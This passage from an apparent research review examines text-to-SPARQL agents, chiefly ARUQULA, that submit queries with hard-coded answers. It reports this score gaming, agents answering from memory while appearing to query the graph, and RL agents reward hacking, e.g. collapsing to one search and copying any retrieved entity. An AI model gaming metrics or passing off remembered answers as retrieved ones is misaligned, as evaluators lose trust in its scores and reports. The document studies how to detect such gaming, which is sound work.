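Several facts support this reading. ARUQULA uses a general-purpose model with instructions adapted from SPINACH, and nothing in the team's account indicates that anyone trained it on the challenge's metric. The agent also had no access to the gold answers. The team's published tool descriptions cover how to search and how to test queries, and they don't mention a score. An agent in this position gets no feedback that could teach it that hard-coding raises its score.

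Hard-coding an answer sometimes loses marks, as the Apollo question shows. This is weaker evidence against gaming than it first appears, because the model had no way to tell which gold answers were wrong. Hard-coding its most likely answer would still have been a sensible way to get a high score on most questions. The lost marks are therefore compatible with either aiming for a high score or trying to give the correct answer.

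Overcompensation is a less convincing explanation for the fakes that scored well. A typed-in true answer can get full marks only if the gold query returned the same answer, which means the graph contained it and at least one query could reach it. The agent may have missed it by trying the wrong one of several similar properties, which would still be compensation for a messy graph, or it may have written the answer down without trying very hard to find it. Brei and colleagues don't say which happened.

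The example of Leipzig's mayor in Gerber and colleagues' talk at the challenge raises the same doubt. One of the two shortcuts on their slide retrieves the mayor from the graph with a single triple pattern. If that pattern worked, the mayor was not missing from the graph, and the BIND query with the hard-coded name was unnecessary.

A third possible cause is pressure to return a result. SPINACH doesn't let the model stop after an empty result. The paper on ARUQULA doesn't say whether the agent kept this rule, but a hard-coded answer would be an easy way to satisfy it. Berezin and colleagues' system, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, also asks the model for a new query when the first one returns nothing. Such rules are reasonable because an empty result usually means a mistake, but any query that returns a row satisfies them.

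Whatever the cause, the organisers can't tell from the score whether the system can find that answer in the graph. The definition used so far doesn't depend on intent, so a fake that gets full credit is specification gaming even if the model was only trying to be accurate. A company that chose ARUQULA for its score would be relying on an ability that the score only partly measured.

The right fix depends on the cause. If faulty data and gold queries cause the fakes, cleaning DB25 should make most of them disappear. If the model tends to hard-code answers it already has, the fakes will continue on clean data, and the developers will have to change the instructions or check the queries. Comparing the rate of fakes on sound and faulty questions would help decide between these explanations. Brei and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their reading is plausible but untested.

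### How much the fakes could have changed the score

Suppose that an agent submits k fakes on a set of n questions, that each fake scores s, and that an honest attempt would have scored h. The fakes then raise the average by

```
k × (s − h) / n
```

On the 100 English questions, replacing an honest failure with a fake that gets full marks adds 0.01 to the average score, and ten such fakes would add 0.10. If the agent could have found the answer honestly, s and h are equal and the fake adds nothing.

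A team from Leipzig University of Applied Sciences had the second-highest score on those questions, 0.5245, which is 0.024 below ARUQULA's. Three fully credited fakes would be enough to account for that lead. On the 50 corporate questions, ARUQULA led by only 0.0041 and each fully credited fake would be worth 0.02, so one would be enough. But Brei and colleagues discuss only DB25, and in the corporate graph the agent would have had to find an answer before it could copy it into a query. Nobody has reported how many fakes the other teams submitted.

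These rankings were also unreliable for other reasons. The organisers ran each system only once, and Dorsch and colleagues could not reproduce the official results for their own agent. Smeros and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for ARUQULA. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so another run could well have produced different queries.

Wrong gold answers can also lower a system's score. If a system lost every mark on 11 questions because of them, its average would fall by 0.11, and it would take 11 fully credited fakes to offset the loss. ARUQULA's overall score could be too high or too low, and the team's account doesn't include enough information to tell which.

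The other teams' error analyses list no fakes, but this is weak evidence that their systems didn't write any, because the analyses started from failures. Dorsch and colleagues examined 40 cases in which their agent had produced at least three errors along the way. A BIND query with the right name runs without any error, so this selection could easily have missed it. Smeros and colleagues looked for the reasons their system had lost marks, so their analysis wouldn't cover a fake that got full marks.

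### Searching the published queries

Outsiders should be able to count the fakes without the team's help. AKSW's *Results* (2025), a page from the association behind the challenge, lists a folder for each competing service. Each folder has two files for DB25, one with the answers in JSON and one with the responses in a small database. The services had to include the generated query in each response, and Tramp states that the organisers recorded the complete response. eccenca's instructions for the evaluation software also show the software writing the responses to a JSON file. The published files should therefore contain every query that ARUQULA submitted.

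The English half of DB25 has only 100 queries, few enough to read in full. Running them all on an empty graph would find most of the queries that return hard-coded constants, and a reader could then search the rest for VALUES, BIND and regex filters. For each suspicious query, the reader would need to check whether the constants came from the question or were the answer. Comparing the query's results with the gold query's on the original data would show whether a fake got credit.

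These checks would undercount fakes because they miss partial ones, such as the query with Leipzig typed in. Reading every query next to its question would catch those too.

The responses don't include the agent's steps, so only the InfAI team, which has the logs, could tell whether a typed-in answer came from memory. A count from the public files and a sample from the private logs would answer most of the questions the paper leaves open.

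### The team's talks in 2025 and 2026

The paper's findings also appear in two talks. At the challenge workshop on 1 June 2025, Gerber and colleagues listed "Query sometimes optimized for answer" among their points for discussion. They suggested better or more restrictive instructions for the model as a possible fix, with a question mark.

A year later the team sounded less hopeful about instructions. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Graphs*, a talk of 3 June 2026, Meyer and Brei (2026) summarised their experience with ARUQULA by saying that language models ignore rules, that the answers are not always good and that checks are needed. They didn't say which rules the models had ignored, so these may or may not include a rule against hard-coded answers.

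The same talk reports a trial of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on text-to-SPARQL. Meyer and Brei found that it was good but inefficient, worked around broken tools and took "shortcuts". If those shortcuts included hard-coded answers, they would suggest that the behaviour doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 mini or on SPINACH's instructions, since Claude Code is a different agent and runs on another company's models.

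However, the slide illustrates the shortcuts with the question about Saxony's biggest city and the same two queries as in 2025. Claude Code may have written similar queries, or the speakers may have reused an old example to explain the term. They give no new query, model version or count. The talk is best read as a report that the speakers, who already knew the problem, thought they saw it again.

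### The 2026 challenge

The second TEXT2SPARQL challenge took place in spring 2026, with 50 DBpedia questions in English and Spanish and 50 corporate questions in English and German. Eight systems took part, including three variants of ARUQULA. The best variant came second in every category, behind SPARQL-LLM, which Smeros and colleagues had entered for the first time. On DBpedia, this ARUQULA variant scored 0.6142 in English and 0.4904 in Spanish, up from 0.2075 the year before. With 50 questions in each language, a faked result that received full credit now added 0.02 to the score for that language.

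The organisers made it easier to find mistakes in the questions. AKSW's *Second International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge* (2026) announced the publication of the services' responses on 20 April, and asked participants to check the questions and results and discuss any problems on GitHub. If overcompensation is the right explanation, better gold queries should somewhat reduce the number of fakes, though errors in DBpedia itself would still lead to some. Counting the fakes in ARUQULA's responses from both years could test this, but only roughly, because the team may also have changed the agent.

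The published metrics don't check for hard-coded answers. AKSW's *Challenge* page lists precision, recall and F1 as the basis of the evaluation, and Smeros and colleagues report only these and nDCG in the 2026 results. All four metrics score the results a query returns, so a query with a hard-coded answer can still get full marks.

According to the page, the only planned analysis of the queries' text is of their complexity, including features such as the number of triple patterns and joins, and the use of LIMIT or GROUP BY. Its stated purpose is to see how well systems handle complicated queries, but it could also expose some fakes. A BIND query with the mayor's name has no triple patterns, which is odd for a question about a graph. The query with Leipzig typed in has one, which would not stand out because almost all the DBpedia queries in the 2025 challenge had between one and three.

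## Search logs: correct answers that the agent never retrieved

Outsiders can't check ARUQULA's steps, but several research groups have logged what similar agents fetched from a graph and compared it with the agents' answers. Most of these agents return a name, such as Burkhard Jung, instead of a SPARQL query, so the logs can show that a model answered without the graph, but not that it wrote the answer into a VALUES or BIND clause. The logs are still relevant because an agent that answers from memory but must submit a query has to put the answer somewhere in that query.

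### Correct, reached and supported

*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. The paper calls an answer correct if it matches the gold answer, and reached if the gold answer is among the entities that the graph returned at any point in the search. An answer is supported if the gold query would still return it when run on the retrieved triples alone.

Suppose the question is where the mayor of Leipzig was born. Two triples support the answer:

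```
dbr:Leipzig        dbo:mayor       dbr:Burkhard_Jung .
dbr:Burkhard_Jung  dbo:birthPlace  dbr:Siegen .
```

Sun and colleagues measure how much of this evidence an agent found. If T is the set of triples it retrieved and S\* is the set of supporting triples for the question, then

```
coverage = |T ∩ S*| / |S*|
```

Three agents could all answer "Siegen" and still differ:

| Supporting triples retrieved | Correct | Reached | Supported | Coverage |
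|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Only Jung's birthplace | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The agent in the middle row supplied the mayor's name from memory and looked up only his birthplace. This is the same kind of shortcut as typing Leipzig into the query.

One of the real questions asks for an airline that operates the Embraer 195 and is based at an airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The answer is Kenya Airways, and establishing it takes four triples. The agent ToG found only the one about her father. Its search then moved on to Mount Kenya and a district of Stockholm, and it named Kenya Airways without having retrieved it. Another agent, PoG, retrieved a single triple linking Kenya Airways to the aircraft and supplied the airport without retrieving it. FoG, the agent that Sun and colleagues built, found all four triples in nine queries.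 All three agents got full marks for the answer. ToG and PoG both had a coverage of 1/4, although of the two only PoG had retrieved the answer.

Both measures can be wrong. An agent can reach an answer by accident, for example if Siegen appears in a long list of German towns. Coverage can understate an answer's support, because a graph may hold the same fact in another triple that is not in S\*. Sun and colleagues point out that full coverage guarantees support, but that an answer can be supported without it.

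### How many correct answers came from elsewhere

ToG (Think-on-Graph) and PoG (Plan-on-Graph) are procedures for exploring a graph with an ordinary language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in these tests. KG-R1, from *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a single agent that learns to search by trial and error, with a reward for successful attempts. FoG learns the same way. KG-R1 and FoG both use a small model with about four billion parameters. Sun and colleagues retrained KG-R1 on the same data as their own agent.

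The researchers logged all four agents on two sets of questions about Wikidata. GTSQA has 1,622 test questions and lists the supporting triples for each. WikiWebQuestions, adapted from an older set of real-world questions, doesn't list them, so the researchers built a list with the help of a language model. Human annotators agreed with the model on 93% of a sample of 200 candidate paths. All figures below are percentages, and coverage is an average over questions.

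| Agent | GTSQA: correct | Reached | Coverage | WikiWebQuestions: correct | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 39.33 | 35.70 | 25.38 | 71.89 | 75.66 | 69.85 |
| ToG | 42.36 | 50.99 | 37.34 | 72.75 | 73.53 | 68.79 |
| KG-R1 | 47.73 | 61.41 | 54.05 | 73.01 | 82.28 | 74.50 |
| FoG | 50.52 | 65.34 | 58.64 | 76.93 | 86.35 | 78.34 |

On GTSQA, PoG was right more often than it reached the answer. Its percentages correspond to 638 correct answers and 579 reached ones. Even if it got every one of those 579 questions right, that leaves 59 correct answers that never appeared in the data it retrieved. With C for the share of questions answered correctly and R for the share reached, the general formula is

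```
unreached share of correct answers ≥ (C − R) / C
                                   = (39.33 − 35.70) / 39.33
                                   ≈ 9.2%
```

The true share is probably higher than this minimum, because an agent can reach the right answer and then give a different one. Each time PoG did that, its search must have missed the answer to one more question that it got right.

On WikiWebQuestions, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero. PoG reached the answer to 75.66% of the questions and got 71.89% right, so it could have retrieved every answer it got right. It failed to reach the other 24.34%, so at most about a third of its correct answers were ones it never reached. The minimum is also zero for the other three agents on both benchmarks. A count of answers that were correct but not reached would give the exact figure, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

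The coverage figures give a second minimum. The share of questions with full coverage can't be higher than the average coverage, which is 25.38% for PoG on GTSQA. PoG therefore answered at least 13.95% of all questions correctly without retrieving every supporting triple, which is more than a third of its correct answers. The same calculation gives about 12% for ToG. Some of these answers may have been supported by triples outside the list.

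KG-R1 failed to retrieve 45.95% of the supporting triples on GTSQA. It also got more than half of the questions wrong, and much of the missing evidence may belong to those questions, so the figure doesn't imply that nearly half of its correct answers lacked evidence.

Models can do well on WikiWebQuestions without a graph. GPT-4o-mini alone answered 68.10% of the questions correctly, less than four points below its score as part of PoG. A high score on WikiWebQuestions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can search a graph. On GTSQA, GPT-4o-mini alone answered only 16.46% correctly, or 20.21% with a majority vote over several attempts. The larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 35.82% with voting. PoG scored about twice as high on GTSQA as its model did alone, so the graph clearly helped, even though some of the correct answers didn't come from it.

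Model memory is the obvious source for correct answers that the agent never retrieved. Canedo (2026) tested this in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* by asking six models 125 Wikidata questions, each with triples that belonged to a different question. When the instructions also let the models use their own knowledge, their average F1 was still 0.231, against 0.627 with the right triples. Almost all of the 0.231 came from questions that the models could answer without a graph, where F1 was 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest.

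When Canedo told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 with the wrong triples dropped to 0.005. This is more encouraging than Meyer and Brei's experience that models ignore rules, but the task was easier. The models answered a single prompt, whereas ARUQULA may take 15 steps and receives the results of its failed queries along the way. The stricter prompt also required a different answer format, which can affect the scoring.

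### Other counts of answers from memory

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested ToG and PoG with GPT-4.1 mini, the model that ARUQULA uses. It weighted each answer, right or wrong, by its source: 1 if the answer came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model combined partial results with its own knowledge, and 0 if it came from the model's memory alone. On Complex WebQuestions, a set of mostly multi-step questions about the older graph Freebase, the average weight was 30.3% for ToG and 37.1% for PoG.

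Several mixtures of the three kinds could produce an average of 37.1%. The mixture with the fewest answers from memory has 74.2% of answers at half weight and none at full weight. So at least 25.8% of PoG's answers must have come from memory alone, and by the same reasoning at least 39.4% of ToG's. On the easier WebQuestionsSP, the averages were 56.5% and 63.3%. Both are above 50%, so the minimum is zero.

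The researchers were comparing these agents with their own system, which performed much better, so they had some incentive to read the logs strictly. Their example is convincing, though. The question was which team with a particular fight song the athlete Nate Robinson had played for. ToG called the model 32 times and PoG called it 30 times, but neither found the team, and both answered from memory. Both gave the University of Washington instead of its football team, so their answers were marked wrong.

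Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, examined whether an agent's correct answers came from its searches or its memory. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search Freebase with four simple commands and tested it on 3,531 questions from Complex WebQuestions. If a retrieved entity appeared word for word in a correct answer, they counted the answer as coming from the search. If the agent had searched but no retrieved entity appeared in the answer, they counted it as coming from memory. Their most accurate seven-billion-parameter version had 205 correct answers from search and 1,203 from memory, so by this count 85% came from memory.

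That is probably too high. When Sun and Kazakov removed the search commands from this version on a sample of 200 questions, its accuracy per attempt fell from 38.4% to 26.4%. Nearly a third of its correct answers seem to have depended on searching, about twice as many as the word-for-word match detects. A search can help a model choose between two names without returning either in the same spelling. But the drop may overstate the value of searching, because a model trained to search could do unusually badly when it can't.

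### What agents learn when training rewards the search

If agents skip evidence because training doesn't reward them for finding it, changing the reward should help. The basic reward in Sun and colleagues' training gives up to 0.7 points for the answer's F1 and 0.3 for reaching the gold answer. An agent that reaches the gold answer and has a perfect F1 gets the full amount, however many supporting triples it skipped. FoG adds a reward equal to the agent's coverage, and the agent gets none of this added reward for a fact it only remembers.

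This requires a list of supporting triples for every training question, and compiling one for an existing question takes a lot of work. Sun and colleagues avoid this by building questions from the triples. They might start with "Who is the mayor of Leipzig?" and its one triple, then replace "Leipzig" with "the city where Johann Sebastian Bach died" and add the triple for Bach's place of death. They made 6,588 questions this way and combined them with existing ones. The table gives the results on GTSQA, averaged over three training runs.

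| Training | Correct (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example searches | 46.19 | 49.85 |
| Then reward for the answer | 46.97 | 51.43 |
| Same, plus a language model's rating of the reasoning | 48.25 | 53.36 |
| Same, plus reward for evidence instead of the rating | 50.52 | 58.64 |

Rewarding the answer barely changed how much evidence the agent found. On WikiWebQuestions, it raised accuracy by 4.25 points and coverage by only 2.28. Adding the evidence reward raised accuracy by another 2.58 points and coverage by another 5.43. Accuracy and coverage rose together on both benchmarks, but even the full version of FoG missed 41% of the supporting triples on GTSQA.

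The agent can also game a reward for retrieving evidence. FoG gets credit for each supporting triple only the first time it retrieves that triple. When Sun and colleagues gave credit every time, 29.4% of the agent's queries fetched a supporting triple it already had, compared with 8.6% under the first-time rule. Coverage on GTSQA fell from 58.64% to 52.21%. In the Leipzig example, where each triple is worth half a point, looking up the mayor ten times would earn five points under the every-time rule, while finding both triples once would earn one.

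Sun and Kazakov found worse versions of this problem. One of their rewards gave credit for the answer, for valid commands, for using a relevant relation, and for a match between the model's stated reasoning and its next command. The agent settled on one search per question, which would have passed a check for graph use alone. It always used the command that lists an entity's relations, which never comes back empty. Of its 1,137 correct answers, only one contained an entity it had retrieved. Over 16 attempts per question, it did no better with the search commands than without them.

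Another of Sun and Kazakov's rewards gave credit when a retrieved entity appeared in the answer. This worked for 250 training steps, and the share of questions answered correctly from the search results rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. Within the next 50 steps, accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero, and searches per question fell from three to one. They think the agent had learned to make one search, copy any entity from the result and stop. This happened in all four training runs. Giving the credit only after two different searches had returned results prevented the collapse for the length of three further runs. FoG's reward is harder to exploit in this way, because copying an arbitrary entity gets no extra reward, but it only works when the trainer already knows which triples the agent should find.

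### Agents that write SPARQL

In *Agentic SPARQL*, Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026) logged 5,814 runs by agents that do submit queries. They split 19 datasets across 118 endpoints (servers that answer SPARQL queries) so that an agent had to work out where the data was. The consultation rate below reflects how fully the agent queried the endpoints that might hold relevant data. The figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

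| What the agent had besides the endpoints' addresses | Accuracy (%) | Consultation rate in successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 90.7 |
| A one-sentence description of each endpoint | 45.4 | 25.8 |
| A tool for retrieving summaries of their structure | 43.5 | 91.7 |

The most accurate setup had by far the lowest consultation rate. Dobriy and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions, which let the agent rule out irrelevant endpoints in advance, so the low rate alone doesn't show that the agent answered from memory. The share of successful runs that queried every endpoint when fewer would have been enough was about 90% without descriptions and 11.0% with them. For one question, about captured ships, all the matching records were on a single endpoint, although the ships as a whole were spread over several. About a quarter of the benchmark's queries have matches on just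 one endpoint.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a check of the successful queries for hard-coded answers. A low consultation rate is suspicious only if the agent skipped an endpoint that the question needed and still returned the right rows. A high rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The much smaller model Qwen3-8B had a rate of 98.6% in its successful runs with the summary tool, but an overall accuracy of only 13.8%.

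Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, ran GRASP, an agent that writes SPARQL queries, with three Qwen3 models on 2,870 questions to compare Wikipedia's tables with Wikidata. They attribute 20% of execution failures to the model answering from what it already knew instead of from the graph. But they inspected only 15 failed cases, five of each type, so the 20% is one case out of five, and the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

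The case shows that the problem isn't confined to ARUQULA or to OpenAI's models. But Wei and colleagues sampled only failed attempts, so we can't tell from their sample how often such answers get credit.

In a pilot study, Wei and colleagues noticed that SPINACH, the agent on which ARUQULA is based, often put only the last step of its reasoning into the final query and left the earlier steps in its exploration. They don't say how often this happened. For the question about Saxony's biggest city, such an agent would find Leipzig in one query and then submit another that retrieves only Leipzig's mayor. Its log would have full coverage, since it looked up everything it needed, but the submitted query would still be partly fake because Leipzig is hard-coded.

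## Experiments that hide names to separate memory from lookup

Search logs can show that an agent never retrieved its answer, but an investigator must still infer where the answer came from. An experimenter can test for memory more directly by hiding names or identifiers that the model might recognise and measuring how far its score falls. The conclusions the test supports depend on which information is hidden.

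### Facts, identifiers and benchmark questions

A model may remember a fact, such as that Burkhard Jung is mayor of Leipzig. It may remember an identifier, such as Wikidata's Q40984 for Skype. It may also remember a published benchmark question with its gold query or answers.

Most fakes written from memory start from a remembered fact. On DBpedia, the model can go straight from the mayor's name to the BIND query. On Wikidata, it can get the mayor's number from a search tool or have the query find the entity by its name:

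```
SELECT ?mayor
WHERE {
  ?mayor rdfs:label "Burkhard Jung"@de .
}
```

This returns every entity with that German name without checking who is mayor. Hard-coded counts and yes/no answers need no identifier. If the model remembers only that Leipzig is Saxony's biggest city, it can still write the partial fake with Leipzig hard-coded.

A remembered identifier helps a model fake a result only when the model also remembers the answer, because it can then type in the answer without a search. An honest query about Skype also needs the identifier Q40984, so remembering it doesn't by itself produce a fake.

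A model that remembers a benchmark question can write either a genuine query or a hard-coded one. If it reproduces the gold query, the rows still come from the graph, so the query is genuine, but the score exaggerates how well the model would handle new questions. If it remembers the gold answers, it can list them in a VALUES clause, along with any mistakes they contain.

Models can know many facts about a graph without knowing its identifiers. Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on STaRK, a benchmark whose graphs identify entities by arbitrary numbers. Without access to the graph, the model's first guess at a name was right for 585 of 2,801 biomedical questions (20.9%) and 61 of 2,665 questions about academic papers (2.3%). When asked for entity numbers instead, the model got one right out of 7,108 questions across three graphs.

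An agent with a search tool can make up for this by recalling a name and then searching for its number. In another test, Bai and colleagues let the agent read the text about each entity but removed the relations between entities. Of the 280 biomedical questions in the sample, the agent still answered 86.0% of the 57 that the model could answer from memory, and 28.3% of the other 223. We'd expect this gap if the model often searched for names it had recalled, though those 57 questions may also have been easier to answer from the text.

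A private graph prevents a model from relying on remembered facts or benchmark questions, provided that nobody has published the graph's contents or the test questions. A newly built graph does the same only if the facts in it are also new. A new graph of Saxon cities, for example, would still contain many facts the model knows. With either kind of graph, the agent can still find the answer while exploring and copy it into the final query. Scores on such graphs aren't necessarily low. In the 2026 TEXT2SPARQL challenge, Smeros and colleagues' system scored 0.85 in English on the corporate graph and 0.72 on DBpedia, though the corporate graph has only 13 classes and 30 properties.

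### Replacing identifiers with random numbers

Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tested 11 open-weight models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, on three versions of each question. For "Who developed Skype?" the versions were:

| Version | Identifiers in the prompt | Graph named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | none | Wikidata |
| Identifiers supplied | `wd:Q40984` is Skype, `wdt:P178` is developer | Wikidata |
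| Identifiers masked | `kg:6211` is Skype, `kg:1548` is developer | "a Knowledge Graph" |

The researchers took the identifiers from the gold query, to imitate a search tool that always finds the right ones. In the masked version, a model can answer correctly by writing:

```
SELECT ?developer
WHERE {
  kg:6211 kg:1548 ?developer .
}
```

A program then puts the real identifiers back so that the query can run on Wikidata.

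Given only the question, the model has to recall both identifiers and combine them correctly. When the prompt supplies them, the model only has to combine them, so the gain shows how much their absence had lowered the score. The masked version gives the same information about what each item means, but the model can no longer use its associations with the real identifiers and with Wikidata. A model that works only from the prompt should do equally well in both versions, so a lower masked score suggests that the model was also using memorized information.

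The main test set was QALD-9-plus, part of a series that researchers have used for over a decade. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, calculated from the published counts, for the seven models that got at least 100 right with the identifiers supplied. The last column gives the share of those correct answers that were lost with masking.

| Model | Question alone | Identifiers supplied | Identifiers masked | Relative loss |
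|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 6.4 | 60.7 | 46.1 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.3 | 55.9 | 49.8 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.3 | 52.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.8 | 46.1 | 39.3 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.2 | 45.4 | 27.4 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 8.0 | 66 |

The low scores in the first column also limit how many queries these models could have faked successfully. A query with the right answer typed in would have counted as correct, so even Mistral-Large wrote at most 30 successful fakes for 471 questions. Without a search tool, these models seldom knew the identifiers needed for either a genuine query or a fake.

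The smallest model in the table lost the largest share of its score under masking. This fits poorly with Gashkov and colleagues' reading of the masking results as strong evidence of memorisation, because that model had presumably memorised the least about Wikidata and got nothing right from the question alone. It may just have been worse at working with unfamiliar identifiers.

Results on their other test set, MCWQ, raise a similar doubt. Few researchers use it, so models are less likely to have memorised it. With the identifiers supplied, the best model answered 24 of 155 questions, and with masked identifiers no model answered more than two. Gashkov and colleagues attribute the poor results to the absence of memorisation, but if the models hadn't memorised MCWQ, masking the identifiers should have had little effect.

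MCWQ's questions often combine several conditions, which gives a model more random numbers to keep apart. The researchers ruled out bad wording as another explanation. They had GPT-4o rewrite 140 of the questions and checked the rewrites by hand. On the rewritten questions, the best score with identifiers supplied was 20 out of 140, and every model scored zero with masked identifiers.

The errors are more direct evidence of memory, because some queries contained real Wikidata identifiers even though the masked prompt didn't mention Wikidata. On QALD-9-plus, eight of the 11 models made this error at a rate between 0.27 and 0.32. On MCWQ, the rate was at most 0.06 for all but one model.

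However, the paper's printed example casts some doubt on these counts. It puts `wdt:P2067`, Wikidata's identifier for mass, next to an invented `kg:is_mass`. The invented identifier looks like a garbled copy of a line in the masked prompt, which would have the form "kg:1548 is mass". If so, the real identifier could have come from the program that reverses the masking. The model's raw output would show whether it did.

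Masking also leaves the question readable, so a model can still recognise "Who developed Skype?" from the benchmark or remember who developed it. If it also knows the developer's Wikidata identifier, it can hard-code it and get the right result.

### Removing the labels instead

Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, approached the problem from the other side. They use "protoknowledge" for information that a model memorises in training and can reuse in a later task without further training. It comes in three forms:

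- Lexical protoknowledge links names to identifiers, such as "Moon" to Q405.
- Hierarchical protoknowledge covers classes, such as the fact that every politician is a person.
- Topological protoknowledge covers the triples that connect entities, including paths of several steps.

They tested each form separately. For the lexical form, they used Wikidata's 200 most common entities and 100 most common properties (its term for predicates). The model they call GPT-4, which their appendix lists as GPT-4o, matched 107 of the entities and 81 of the properties. The much smaller Llama 3 8B matched nine entities and four properties. Recall dropped quickly for less common items. On a random sample of 1,000 entities, Llama 3 70B got 24 right, all from the more popular half.

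Ranaldi and colleagues describe this test as going from a name to an identifier, but the prompt they print does the reverse. The direction matters because a model that hard-codes an answer must write the answer's identifier, which may be harder than recognising one.

In the hierarchical test, GPT-4o named the correct parent class for 34 of the 36 DBpedia classes directly under Person. The topological test is the most relevant to faked queries. The researchers took the pairs of an entity and a property in each gold query, such as Leipzig and "mayor", and asked the model to complete the triple. They then checked the result against the graph. If T_Q is the set of pairs in the gold query and T_predicted is the set that the model completed correctly, the score is

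```
SPS = |T_predicted ∩ T_Q| / |T_Q|
```

GPT-4o scored 59.0% on the DBpedia version of QALD-9-plus and 27.3% on the Wikidata version. Ranaldi and colleagues think DBpedia's readable IRIs explain the difference. A model that can complete "Leipzig, mayor" could hard-code the mayor. But the score probably overstates how many final answers a model knows, because any mountain would complete a pair such as "type, mountain", while the question may ask for the highest one.

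The models then wrote queries under three conditions: with the necessary IRIs and their labels, with the IRIs alone, and with no IRIs or labels. The table shows the average F1 (out of 100) on the Wikidata questions for the four models that also took the lexical test.

| Model | IRIs and labels | IRIs only | Neither | Common properties matched, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 58.0 | 25.1 | 81 |
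| Llama 3 70B | 57.9 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.7 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.8 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 18 |

Ranaldi and colleagues take GPT-4o's small drop in score without labels as a sign of lexical protoknowledge. The last column makes this less convincing. Llama 3 8B matched only four of the 100 properties, yet it kept 81% of its score without labels, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. Many questions probably don't require the model to recognise the identifiers. In Wikidata, Q marks an entity and P a property, so a model can write `wd:Q40984 wdt:P178 ?developer` without knowing what P178 means.

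Performance without any IRIs depends more clearly on memory. For each question, the researchers checked whether the model wrote a correct query and whether it passed the topological test. When the prompt contained no IRIs, the two results agreed more often than they disagreed. With IRIs and labels supplied, they disagreed slightly more often. We'd expect this pattern if memory matters most when the prompt contains the least information, though popular entities could also make both tasks easier.

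The researchers also report that GPT-4o had passed the lexical test for 41 of the 50 correct queries they examined in the version without labels. To show that this knowledge helped, they would need the same figure for its failed queries.

### Hiding the entities in the graph

In *Privacy-protected Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Ning, Xu and colleagues (2025) left the question readable but replaced the names of entities in the graph with meaningless identifiers, except for entities named in the question. All their systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. A program turned any identifiers in the final answer back into names.

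The researchers scored each system on all 1,639 WebQuestionsSP test questions, and then on the 535 that the model had failed to answer without the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Method | All questions | Questions the model couldn't answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | explores the graph and answers | 64.9 | 8.2 |
| PoG | explores the graph and answers | 61.4 | 12.6 |
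| TrustUQA | writes a formal query | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| KB-BINDER | writes a formal query | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| KB-BINDER-R | same, with examples chosen for each question | 37.0 | 11.7 |

By these percentages, ToG answered about 1,064 questions correctly, including only about 44 that the model couldn't answer alone. The answers to some of the other 1,020 may also have been easy to find in the graph. But ToG did slightly worse than the model without a graph, so the search probably contributed little.

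TrustUQA and KB-BINDER held steady because a query needs only a starting entity and the right predicates. The database supplies the answer, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. KB-BINDER-R, however, fell sharply here, though it held steady at about 62% on another benchmark, GrailQA. Ning and colleagues don't explain this exception.

Hiding entities this way would block many fakes that rely on memory. A model couldn't recall which meaningless identifier stands for Burkhard Jung, and a filter on his name would match nothing. An agent could still copy the identifier from an earlier result, and it could hard-code counts or yes/no answers as easily as before.

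*Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) also disguises the questions, using a single list to replace names in both the questions and the source documents. This makes a remembered benchmark question harder to recognise. The researchers asked models to reconstruct the original names, which is a useful check because the remaining details can reveal which entity is meant.

### Why scores fall when names disappear

Hiding names can lower a score even when the model doesn't need its memory. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names with numbered placeholders in 11 benchmarks, then restored the names in the answers before scoring. On RGB, a benchmark that tests whether a model can answer from documents in the prompt, all five models' scores fell by between 0.22 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-4o mini that the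 text was anonymised didn't help.

Deußer and colleagues' software missed almost a tenth of the names, which may have made some passages inconsistent. Even so, the losses are large enough that we can't attribute the whole masking effect in Gashkov and colleagues' study to memory. Masking the identifiers of a graph the models have never seen would help separate the effect of memory from that of an unfamiliar format. If scores fell just as far there, the format would be the more likely explanation.

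A model can rely on memory without hard-coding the answer. It can use a memorized identifier, such as Q40984 for Skype, in a query that retrieves the answer, or look up who developed Skype even if it has memorized that too. Neither Gashkov and colleagues nor Ranaldi and colleagues report how many of the correct queries contained a hard-coded answer.

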